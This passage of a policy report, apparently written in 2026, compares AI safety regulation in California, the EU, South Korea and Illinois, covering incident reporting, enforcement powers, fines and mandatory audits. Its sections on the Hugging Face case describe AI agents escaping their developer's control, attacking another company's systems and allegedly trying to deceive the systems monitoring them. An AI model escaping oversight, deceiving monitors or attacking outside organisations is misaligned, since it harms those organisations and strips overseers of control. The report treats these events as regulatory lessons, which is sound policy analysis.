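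The remaining reply is to start with disclosure and add other rules later. Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argues in *California's AI law works by staying narrow* that a disclosure law leaves room for experiments and lets later rules respond to demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. John Bailey of the conservative American Enterprise Institute similarly argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report on the California, New York and Illinois laws, that mandated transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument if the disclosures tell legislators what they need to know, but in the Hugging Face case, the most useful information reached the public and the state through channels other than the disclosures.

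### What the Hugging Face intrusion revealed about the law

About 700 AI agents took part in the roughly two-and-a-half-day attack on Hugging Face, according to California's complaint as described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. The table shows who told whom about the attack, and on what legal basis.

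| Date in 2026 | What happened | Duty or power behind it |
|---|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI announced the incident publicly | None under SB 53 |
| Days later | Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes by their own models | None under SB 53 |
| August 21 | OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 | None |
| August 26 | OpenAI published a report on the incident | None under SB 53 |
| September | The Attorney General announced a formal investigation | General enforcement of state law |
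| September 30 | The Attorney General served a subpoena on OpenAI | Investigative power |
| November 16 | The Attorney General sued OpenAI | Unfair competition and public nuisance law |

The state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Under the statute's definitions, three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic damage. An unsupervised cyberattack is the kind of conduct covered by the definition of catastrophic risk, but the definition also requires far greater harm than access to five datasets.

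The fourth kind requires no harm, only that a model deceive its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. It might apply here, because the Attorney General's complaint alleges that OpenAI's models tried to deceive the systems monitoring them. But a model can attack another company without deceiving its developer, and even deception may not materially raise catastrophic risk. An official would have had to stretch the definition to get this early warning.

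OpenAI itself drew attention to the gap. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state in August to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI's proposed definition covers conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. It would cover the Hugging Face incident without requiring that anyone be hurt, but it would not cover a model that escaped its developer's controls without affecting other companies.

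SB 53 could still apply even if OpenAI had no duty to report the incident. OpenAI's framework has to describe how the company manages risks from internal use, including the risk of models circumventing oversight. If OpenAI had promised a particular safeguard there and then left it out, the Attorney General could seek a penalty for breaking the framework. Much would depend on how firmly OpenAI had worded the promise, which is the weak-plan problem again. A court might also have to decide whether a model counts as a frontier model before its training is complete.

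### The lawsuit against OpenAI

*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. The suit also alleges that the company's public promises about safety were deceptive. In their accounts of the legal claims, Xinhua and the Associated Press mention the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, but not SB 53.

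The older laws have some advantages for the state. SB 53 provides only for a fine when a developer breaks its duties. In the present suit, Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). An order to test models differently could affect OpenAI far more than a fine.

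The penalties are smaller, at $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. Eighty incidents counted once against each defendant would come to $400,000, but counting every misled customer separately could make the total far larger.

The investigation also obtained information that had not become public under SB 53. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, the company admitted to investigators that agents had escaped its control in tests more than 80 times, and it had made only 27 of these cases public. Most of the others may have been minor, but a legislator relying on public disclosures would have known about only around a third of the incidents.

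OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. The objection has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed escapes of their own. A developer that sees a competitor publish bad news and then face a lawsuit may publish less, unless the law requires every developer to disclose. The court has not yet decided whether OpenAI did anything unlawful.

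### What enforcement looks like after eleven months

Outsiders cannot yet count the incidents that developers have reported under SB 53. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first anonymized summary until January 1, 2027. The Attorney General must start publishing a similar summary of whistleblower reports on the same date. Penalties are easier to track because the state can recover them only through a civil action.

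The Attorney General's office announced the subpoena in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) and added that it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law more broadly. Cheng (2026) reported in *Rob Bonta* that Bonta said at the time that the office was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic. That remark is not an allegation that Anthropic broke the law.

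Governor Gavin Newsom responded to the incidents in September by ordering state agencies to develop new safety plans. The order revived parts of SB 1047, a stricter bill that Newsom had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The recommendations that followed on November 18 included wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development, and state power to order an emergency shutdown. They also included a power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors without human input.

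The shutdown proposal was a sharp change of direction. A CSIS analysis running to June 2026 had observed that shutdown duties had little support left and that none of the newer state bills contained one. A few months of incidents seem to have made such a power acceptable again, although the legislature may still reject the proposal.

### Can the state check what companies tell it?

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. The group expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. This forecast was fairly accurate in the OpenAI case, where the company's own announcement came months before the subpoena.

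*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), gives a more optimistic account of the design. It describes SB 53 as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to choose their own safety practices, since they have most of the expertise, and government bodies verify the companies' claims. The report presents this as a way to avoid acting too early or too late, because disclosure is supposed to supply the evidence for later rules.

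SB 53 relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they say. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries and reviews incident reports, but the law gives it no right to enter a company, run tests on a model or demand the full assessment behind a summary. Developers can remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, though they must keep the complete version for five years. That version would help an investigator with a subpoena, but not an official who has no reason to suspect anything.

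Singer and colleagues accept that California needs to do more. They want the state to build more capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement. They also identify choices officials can make in applying the present law, such as how detailed a framework should be and which incident reports deserve attention first. A strict reading of the ten subjects could make the weakest frameworks harder to defend, even without an amendment.

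People able to do this work are in demand. Since contributing to the Carnegie report, one member of its writing group has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. California has enacted laws on outside AI auditors, who could eventually take over some of the checking.

### Federal attempts to displace the state laws

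The Trump administration wants a single, lighter national standard. Its executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also put funding pressure on states, and the money at stake included federal support for broadband, according to IAPP. In March 2026 the White House sent legislative recommendations to Congress. CSIS summarizes their aim as a light-touch federal law that would preempt existing and future state AI laws.

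Neither document cancels a state law. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that a challenge under the order would need further agency action or a court case, and advises companies to assume until then that the California and New York requirements apply in full. The government could argue in court that a state law impedes interstate commerce or conflicts with federal policy. The conflict argument looks difficult while Congress has passed no comparable statute, because a company can both publish a safety plan in California and take part in the voluntary federal testing scheme.

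SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. The contract exception has received less attention than preemption, but it might let a federal agency relieve a supplier of a particular state duty without a vote in Congress. For example, an agency could require secrecy about a model it had commissioned.

Congress has so far been reluctant to displace state laws wholesale. In 2025 it considered but dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation. That November, a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general opposed a preemption clause proposed for the annual defence bill (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). The executive order did not stop the states either. Hochul signed the RAISE Act just over a week after the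 order, and signed the amendments in the same month as the White House recommendations.

A federal law could also copy the state laws instead of overriding them. CSIS thinks the state experiments could serve as a blueprint, since the more modest ones have become law and resemble what the industry already does. Americans for Responsible Innovation fears that Congress would adopt SB 53 as it stands and prevent states from adding verification later. If Congress preempted the state laws without a replacement, companies' frameworks would become voluntary again. A preemption clause that covered only AI-specific laws might still let California pursue cases like the one against OpenAI, because unfair competition and public nuisance law apply to all businesses.

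## What powers does an AI regulator need to enforce binding duties?

An AI regulator needs the power to obtain documents, test models, order changes and impose fines large enough to matter to a large company. It also needs technical staff who can use those powers. The European Commission has had these legal powers over general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Unlike California's officials, it can demand a model's weights. By early December it had sent questions to more than 30 companies but apparently had not fined any of them. South Korea's AI law is also binding, but its fines are so small and its enforcement so delayed that for now it works much like guidance.

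### What the EU requires of developers

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 53 requires these companies, which the Act calls providers, to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. These duties began on August 2, 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

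Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. Article 51 presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model, for example because it acts with a lot of autonomy or can use many tools. The provider of a model with systemic risk has four extra duties under Article 55:

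- It evaluates the model, including by red-teaming it.
- It assesses and reduces the systemic risks.
- It records serious incidents and reports them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
- It protects the model and the computers it runs on from intruders.

CSIS found that the EU rules cover more models and a wider range of risks and harms than any current US state law, including large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. They also differ from California's SB 53 in what counts as a breach, because Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires a developer to reduce the risk itself, not just follow its own plan. However, the Act does not specify how much reduction is enough.

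### How the Code of Practice helps

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns these broad duties into steps. The Commission published it on July 10, 2025, after a process with nearly 1,000 participants, according to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter concerns only models with systemic risk.

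A company that signs the safety chapter writes a safety framework, decides in advance what level of risk it will accept, tests the model against that level and sends the AI Office a report. The chapter also gives the company two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The five-day deadline could apply to a case like OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face, which fell outside California's reporting rule, though lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers that incident.

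Signing the Code is voluntary. A signatory can point to the Code as evidence that it complies with the Act, while a company that doesn't sign must prove compliance another way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta has the same legal duties as its competitors, so its refusal mainly means that it must explain its own compliance methods to the AI Office.

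The Code only partly solves the problem of weak plans because signatories still decide how much risk is acceptable, though the AI Office can challenge their decision.

### The Commission's powers, step by step

| Step | AI Act article | What the Commission can do | Main condition or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request documents | 91 | Demand the model's documentation and other information needed to assess compliance | It must give its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline |
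| Interview | None for models | Invite the provider to a "structured dialogue" | It cannot compel individual employees to answer |
| Evaluate the model | 92 | Test the model itself or appoint independent experts | The documents were insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
| Require measures | 93 | Tell the provider to comply with its duties or reduce a risk | To require risk reduction, it needs serious and substantiated concern from an evaluation |
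| Restrict, withdraw or recall | 93 | Limit sales of the model or take it off the EU market | The measure must be necessary and appropriate |
| Fine | 101 | Impose up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider acted intentionally or negligently and has had a chance to respond |

The European Commission's help page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the first tool of choice. If these fail, officials can use their formal powers. A company can be fined just for refusing an information request, one of the early steps, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

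The power to evaluate is unusually strong. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lets officials ask for source code, model weights and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. Officials can also make the provider switch off any logging of their activity. Otherwise, the company might see the tests and train its model to pass them without making it any safer.

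The lack of a power to interview matters because an engineer may know about a skipped test that no document mentions. The EU has given the AI Office this kind of power over AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, but not over the models inside them. If a company builds a system on its own model, officials investigating the system can enter its business premises in the EU, copy records, seal rooms and ask staff for explanations. They can fine a company that resists up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). An inspection of ChatGPT in Dublin might reveal something about the underlying model, but most of the people who trained it work in California.

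Whistleblowers can fill part of the gap. The AI Office has a secure channel for people who work with model providers and another for businesses that build on the models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, to prevent serious damage to health or safety. Even if a model is dangerous, the Commission needs initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act. A market ban would also do little about a model that its developer uses only internally, or one whose weights thousands of people have already downloaded.

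### Working out the maximum fine

The Commission can fine a provider that negligently fails to assess a systemic risk up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for companies with turnover below €500 million. The actual fine depends on how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

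The €600 million maximum is hundreds of times higher than the $1 million per violation under SB 53, but it is only about eleven days of this company's revenue. The company might risk the fine if a two-month delay would let a competitor take its largest customers. Losing access to the EU market would probably deter it more.

### Safeguards for companies

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, plus annexes of evidence. The company receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the rest of the file under confidentiality terms.

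Other safeguards protect the company's technology during an evaluation. The Commission has to specify what access it wants and keep that access appropriate to the purpose of the test. When it appoints an outside expert, it must consider whether the expert shares owners or staff with an AI provider, and any contracts between the two over at least the previous 12 months. The company can object to the expert in writing.

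The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts this period, up to a general limit of ten years. The Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. This process is slow enough that a frontier model may be obsolete before the case ends.

### The first four months of enforcement

On August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers began, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests included additional questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and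 Asia received requests about safety, security and training.

After the summer's incidents, a Commission spokesman told AI providers on September 11 to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organizations. Both companies had voluntarily supplied documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

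Unlike regulators under Japan's soft law, the AI Office can threaten to fine companies for not answering. Nobody outside the Commission and the companies yet knows whether the answers were better.

The investigation may still fail on a legal point. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. But Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The exemption would also be harder to invoke for a model already on sale. If the lawyers are right, the Commission has strong powers over released models but very weak ones over the experiments in which a developer might first lose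 control.

Politics may also make the Commission cautious. When it fined Google €890 million under a competition law for digital markets, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of serious consequences. Researchers and civil-society groups had urged the Commission to use its powers over AI anyway. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

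### What the digital omnibus changed

The digital omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Most of these rules will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028. The omnibus did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models. While the package was under negotiation, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that the delay would not directly affect the Commission's powers under Articles 91 to 93.

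The omnibus strengthened enforcement in some respects. It gave the AI Office its powers to inspect AI systems and banned, from December 2, systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. In January, the Commission had to use a different law to investigate X over Grok's images, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

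But it also removed from Article 56(6) the Commission's power to give a code of practice "general validity" throughout the EU. That power might have extended the Code to companies like Meta that had not signed it.

### Who does the work at the AI Office

In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, a Commission official told Soares. The regulation and compliance team had 34 people and the AI safety team had 38. More than 30 companies are answering questions, so the compliance team has about one person per company, and some of those companies have large legal departments. The Commission has asked for 38 more people in the 2027 budget.

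Even that increase would leave the office far below what the think tank Pour Demain recommended. Its report, as described by Lawfare, called for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models alone by 2030. The omnibus says that the AI Office shall have "adequate resources", but makes this subject to the normal budget process, so no money is guaranteed.

The office can draw on outside experts. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 60 independent experts, including AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. They advise on how to evaluate models and can alert the office to systemic risks. On October 9, the panel held a special meeting on models escaping control and AI that improves itself. Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate is the office's lead scientific adviser. Part-time advisers can help design a test, but the office needs permanent staff to run it, argue with the company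 about the result and defend the decision in court.

Touzet wants the office to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. That seems sensible, because a poorly contained frontier model is more urgent than a small developer's missing copyright policy.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on January 22, 2026, imposes binding duties but is much more lenient than the EU's law. Article 32 requires companies to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout an AI system's life, monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. It applies only to systems that meet a threshold of 10^26 computing operations, use the most advanced technology, and pose a serious risk to people's lives, safety or basic rights. The Guardian reported in January 2026 that, according to officials, no model in the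 world yet met these criteria.

| | EU rules for general-purpose models | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold for the main safety duties | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations, plus two other criteria |
| Documents and inspections | Documents and access to the model, but no on-site inspections for models | Documents and on-site inspections |
| Orders | Reduce risks; restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Stop or correct a violation |
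| Maximum fine | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 30 million won, about $21,000 |
| Delay before penalties | One year, which ended in August 2026 | At least one year, until January 2027 or later |

Article 40 lets the ministry investigate suspected violations, demand documents, send officials into a company's offices and order it to stop or correct what it is doing. But a company can be fined only for failing to tell users that they are dealing with AI, failing to appoint a representative in Korea when the law requires one, or defying an order. If a company skipped the safety assessment, the ministry would have to discover this and order it to do the assessment, and the company would face a fine only if it refused.

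The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. During that time it also planned to investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious human rights violations.

### Is a weak binding law any better than guidance?

Korea's $21,000 fine is less than a frontier developer would spend on a few days of careful testing, so it gives the company little financial reason to comply. In practice, Korea's law differs from guidance mainly because officials can enter an office and issue an order, and because a foreign company above a certain size must have a representative in the country to receive it. Japan's AI Promotion Act gives officials none of these powers.

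A legal duty can also have effects outside the statute. A bank may refuse to buy from a supplier that openly breaks the law, and a lawyer suing after an accident can point to the breach. A parliament can also raise an existing fine much more easily than it can create an inspectorate after a disaster. These advantages mostly depend on someone noticing a violation, which is unlikely while the ministry investigates only exceptional cases.

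The EU's first year suggests that delaying penalties is less damaging than making them small. Between August 2025 and August 2026, the Commission could not fine model providers, but they knew it would soon be able to. Most of the relevant companies signed the Code, and the AI Office received information from them. The threat of later fines was probably not the only reason, since some had already made similar promises in Seoul. A Korean developer, by contrast, can expect a fine of only $21,000 once its grace period ends, so it has much less reason to prepare.

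### Do binding rules slow innovation or drive companies away?

Opponents argue that binding rules divert money from research, favour large companies and encourage developers to leave. The best evidence, which supports some of these concerns, comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half. The paper's economic model implied that consumers' benefit from apps fell by about a third in the long run. The paper mainly compares periods before and after the law, so other changes in the app store could account for part of the decline.

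Comparisons with the United States help to separate the effects of the GDPR from those of other events. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) found 17.6 percent fewer weekly deals for EU technology ventures relative to American ones, and 39.6 percent less money in the average deal. The study covered only the first few months, when some investors may have been waiting to see how the law worked.

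*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses seven years of data from a large cloud-computing provider. After the GDPR, EU companies stored 26 percent less data and did 15 percent less data processing than comparable US companies. The law made data an estimated 20 percent more expensive on average. The study's design is probably the strongest of the three. The law was partly meant to reduce the storage of personal data, so the fall is not purely a loss.

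The GDPR also seems to have helped large companies at first. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) followed more than 27,000 websites in *Privacy and Market Concentration*. A week after enforcement began, the sites used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent. Most of the overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, though it lasted in advertising.

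These results carry over only partly to frontier AI. The GDPR applies to almost every business that handles personal data, including solo app developers, while Article 55 applies to a small number of companies that can afford very large training runs. If a provider with €20 billion in turnover hired 50 safety specialists at €300,000 each, it would spend €15 million a year, or less than 0.1 percent of its turnover. A delayed release could cost it far more, but none of the GDPR studies measures that kind of cost.

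Thresholds also create a risk that a growing company may stop just below one. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) studied French labour rules that begin at 50 employees. They found that companies just below the limit responded less to new business opportunities, and estimated that the rules reduced total innovation by 5 to 6 percent. An AI developer near California's $500 million revenue threshold might behave similarly, but an ambitious developer is unlikely to give up a much better model just to stay below a computing threshold.

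The EU's rules apply according to where a company offers its model, so moving abroad would not help it avoid them. It would have to stop serving the EU or keep some products out. In 2024, Meta kept a new model that could process images out of the EU and blamed the unpredictability of European regulation. Its dispute was largely about using personal data for training, so the case is better evidence about the effects of privacy law than about those of safety testing.

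Withdrawing a model can hurt its users, at least briefly. Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT in spring 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more people in Italy used tools to get around the block. People and businesses rely on AI much more now, so a recall today could be far more disruptive. It could also be less effective than officials expect if users find another way to reach the model.

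Delays by regulators can add to the cost of compliance. The European Union's omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), states that delays in preparing technical standards and national authorities made compliance with the rules for high-risk systems a heavier burden than expected. Companies had to prepare for duties without knowing exactly how to meet them. A safety law for frontier models could cause the same problem if it required tests that nobody had yet agreed on.

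No study has yet measured how the EU's rules affect frontier developers, and the enforcement powers are only four months old. The GDPR studies measure what companies stopped doing, but not the harm the law prevented. The benefit of a rule against catastrophic risk could be preventing a single disaster, and that benefit would not appear in data on investment or new products.

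## What would a mandatory safety audit require?

A mandatory safety audit needs a standard to check the company against, a competent and independent auditor, access to confidential material, and a penalty for companies that refuse. Illinois is the first US state to require such audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm memorandum by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill, SB 315, on July 6, 2026, and the audits begin in 2028. They will mainly check whether a developer followed its own safety plan, and the law does not require the auditor to test any models.

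### Which companies must have an audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same thresholds as California. The audit duty applies only to large frontier developers (more than $500 million in annual revenue). From January 1, 2028, they must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework much like the one California requires.

Another duty starts a year earlier, on January 1, 2027. From then, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois unless it has filed a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency and paid a fee. The statement lists the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts. The agency can charge a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file. The Act gives the agency no safety test to apply before it accepts a statement, so the agency registers companies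 without approving their models.

The fees pay for administering the law, and the auditor's bill is separate. If administration cost $2 million a year and eight companies shared it equally, each would owe $250,000. The Act requires a "pro rata" share but does not specify whether larger companies pay more.

### What the auditor does

The auditor checks whether the company complied with Section 10 of the Act, which closely follows California's rules on frameworks, reports on new models, summaries of internal risks and false statements. The duty to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours is in Section 15, and the whistleblower protections are in Section 20. An auditor might come across a late incident report while checking how the company followed its plan, but the Act does not require the auditor to look for one.

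The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify without permanent AI staff if it had worked with such experts before. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, which may bias the findings. Illinois also does not license auditors, while California and Virginia have begun working on licensing them, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

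The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises, sign a confidentiality agreement, and take no notes or copies. The Act does not mention interviewing staff or running tests on a model. An auditor could argue that both are necessary, but the Act does not appoint anyone to decide.

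The auditor's report must contain:

- a description of whether the developer "substantially complied" with Section 10
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for better compliance
- a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority
- the names of the people who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest they have, and how the firm manages such conflicts
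- the methods of the audit and the kind of information the auditor reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

### What the state and the public learn

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. As in California, the developer can remove trade secrets and security details. It must describe and justify what it removes, as far as it can without revealing the secret.

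Officials can request access to the report, but they will see it with the developer's redactions. They might learn that a company skipped a test without learning which dangerous ability the test was meant to detect. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward, so the evidence should still be available for a later lawsuit.

A bad audit result is not an offence in itself, and the company does not have to accept the recommendations. But a company that breaks its own framework commits an offence, so an auditor's report of a breach could lead to a case. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. Nobody else can sue under the Act. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a careless report.

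Illinois has tried to keep weaker federal rules from replacing its audit requirement. As in California, a developer can comply with the Act by following a federal law or guidance document that the state has designated. But Illinois can designate only one that requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to its own.

### An example with dates and sums

A company that has already trained a frontier model and earns $600 million in 2028 would first qualify as a large frontier developer on January 1, 2029.

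| Date | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2029 | Have its framework on its website, follow it, and have a disclosure statement on file |
| April 1, 2029 | Have an auditor, because the audit duty begins 90 days after it qualifies |
| September 1, 2029 | Nothing yet; in this example, the auditor delivers the report |
| October 1, 2029 | Publish the summary and redacted report by this date, 30 days later |
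| 2030 | Retain an auditor for the next annual audit |

The September date is an assumption, because the Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit. The 30 days start only when the company receives the report, so a company that dislikes a draft has a reason to prolong discussion of it. The Attorney General could argue that an unfinished audit does not satisfy the Act, but it is unclear how long a court would wait before agreeing.

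If the company never hires an auditor, its first penalty could be as much as $1 million, which is 0.17 percent of its annual revenue, or about 15 hours of sales. Each later penalty could be as much as $3 million, which is 0.5 percent, or just under two days of sales. Skipping three annual audits could cost the company $7 million if the state sued each time and won the maximum.

An audit would probably cost less than the penalties. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates very roughly that a basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a more thorough one $1 million or more. The penalties therefore give this company a reason to buy an audit, but not necessarily a thorough one. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million in about half an hour, so the bad publicity from refusing an audit would probably worry it more than the fine.

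### What an audit can establish

People who call for AI audits may want to know whether a company followed its safety plan, whether the plan is good enough, or whether the model is safe, and answering each question requires different evidence.

| Question | How an auditor could answer it | Does Illinois require an answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company follow its plan? | Compare the plan with test records, release decisions and what staff did | Yes |
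| Is the plan adequate? | Compare the plan with an outside standard and with the dangers of the company's models | Mostly no, though the auditor must assess internal controls |
| Is the model safe? | Test the model and its safeguards, and study how people use it | No |

A company's plan might promise two days of tests to see whether its AI model can help someone make biological weapons. An auditor who found complete records of both days would report that the company complied. But a biosecurity expert might think two days is far too short, and even a month of tests could miss a dangerous ability.

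The auditor partly judges the plan by assessing internal controls. If the head of safety can object to a release but cannot stop it, the auditor should report this. But the auditor does not have to comment on whether the company has set its danger threshold too high.

The ban on false statements could also bring the auditor closer to assessing whether the model is safe. If a developer announces that its model cannot help an amateur make a weapon, the auditor has a reason to examine the evidence, though this applies only to claims the company chooses to make.

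Starting with compliance makes sense because records can show whether a test took place, while experts still disagree about how much risk is acceptable. But a compliance audit does not solve the problem of weak plans under California's law, because a developer whose plan promised very little could still pass.

A mandatory audit may also give the public too much confidence. Financial auditors have long struggled with an "expectations gap", because many people believe an audit guarantees there is no fraud, while auditors promise much less. A developer that advertised a clean Illinois audit could create a similar misunderstanding about whether its models are safe.

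### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a much more ambitious audit. Its lead author is Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief and the founder of AVERI, a nonprofit institute that promotes such audits. The paper's other contributors come from more than twenty organizations and do not necessarily endorse all of it.

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as verifying a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks depend on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Their audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, while Illinois covers only catastrophic risk.

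The paper also defines the frontier by ability instead of computing power or revenue. The frontier includes any general-purpose system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. This definition would cover a well-funded laboratory that sells almost nothing, which Illinois's revenue threshold leaves out.

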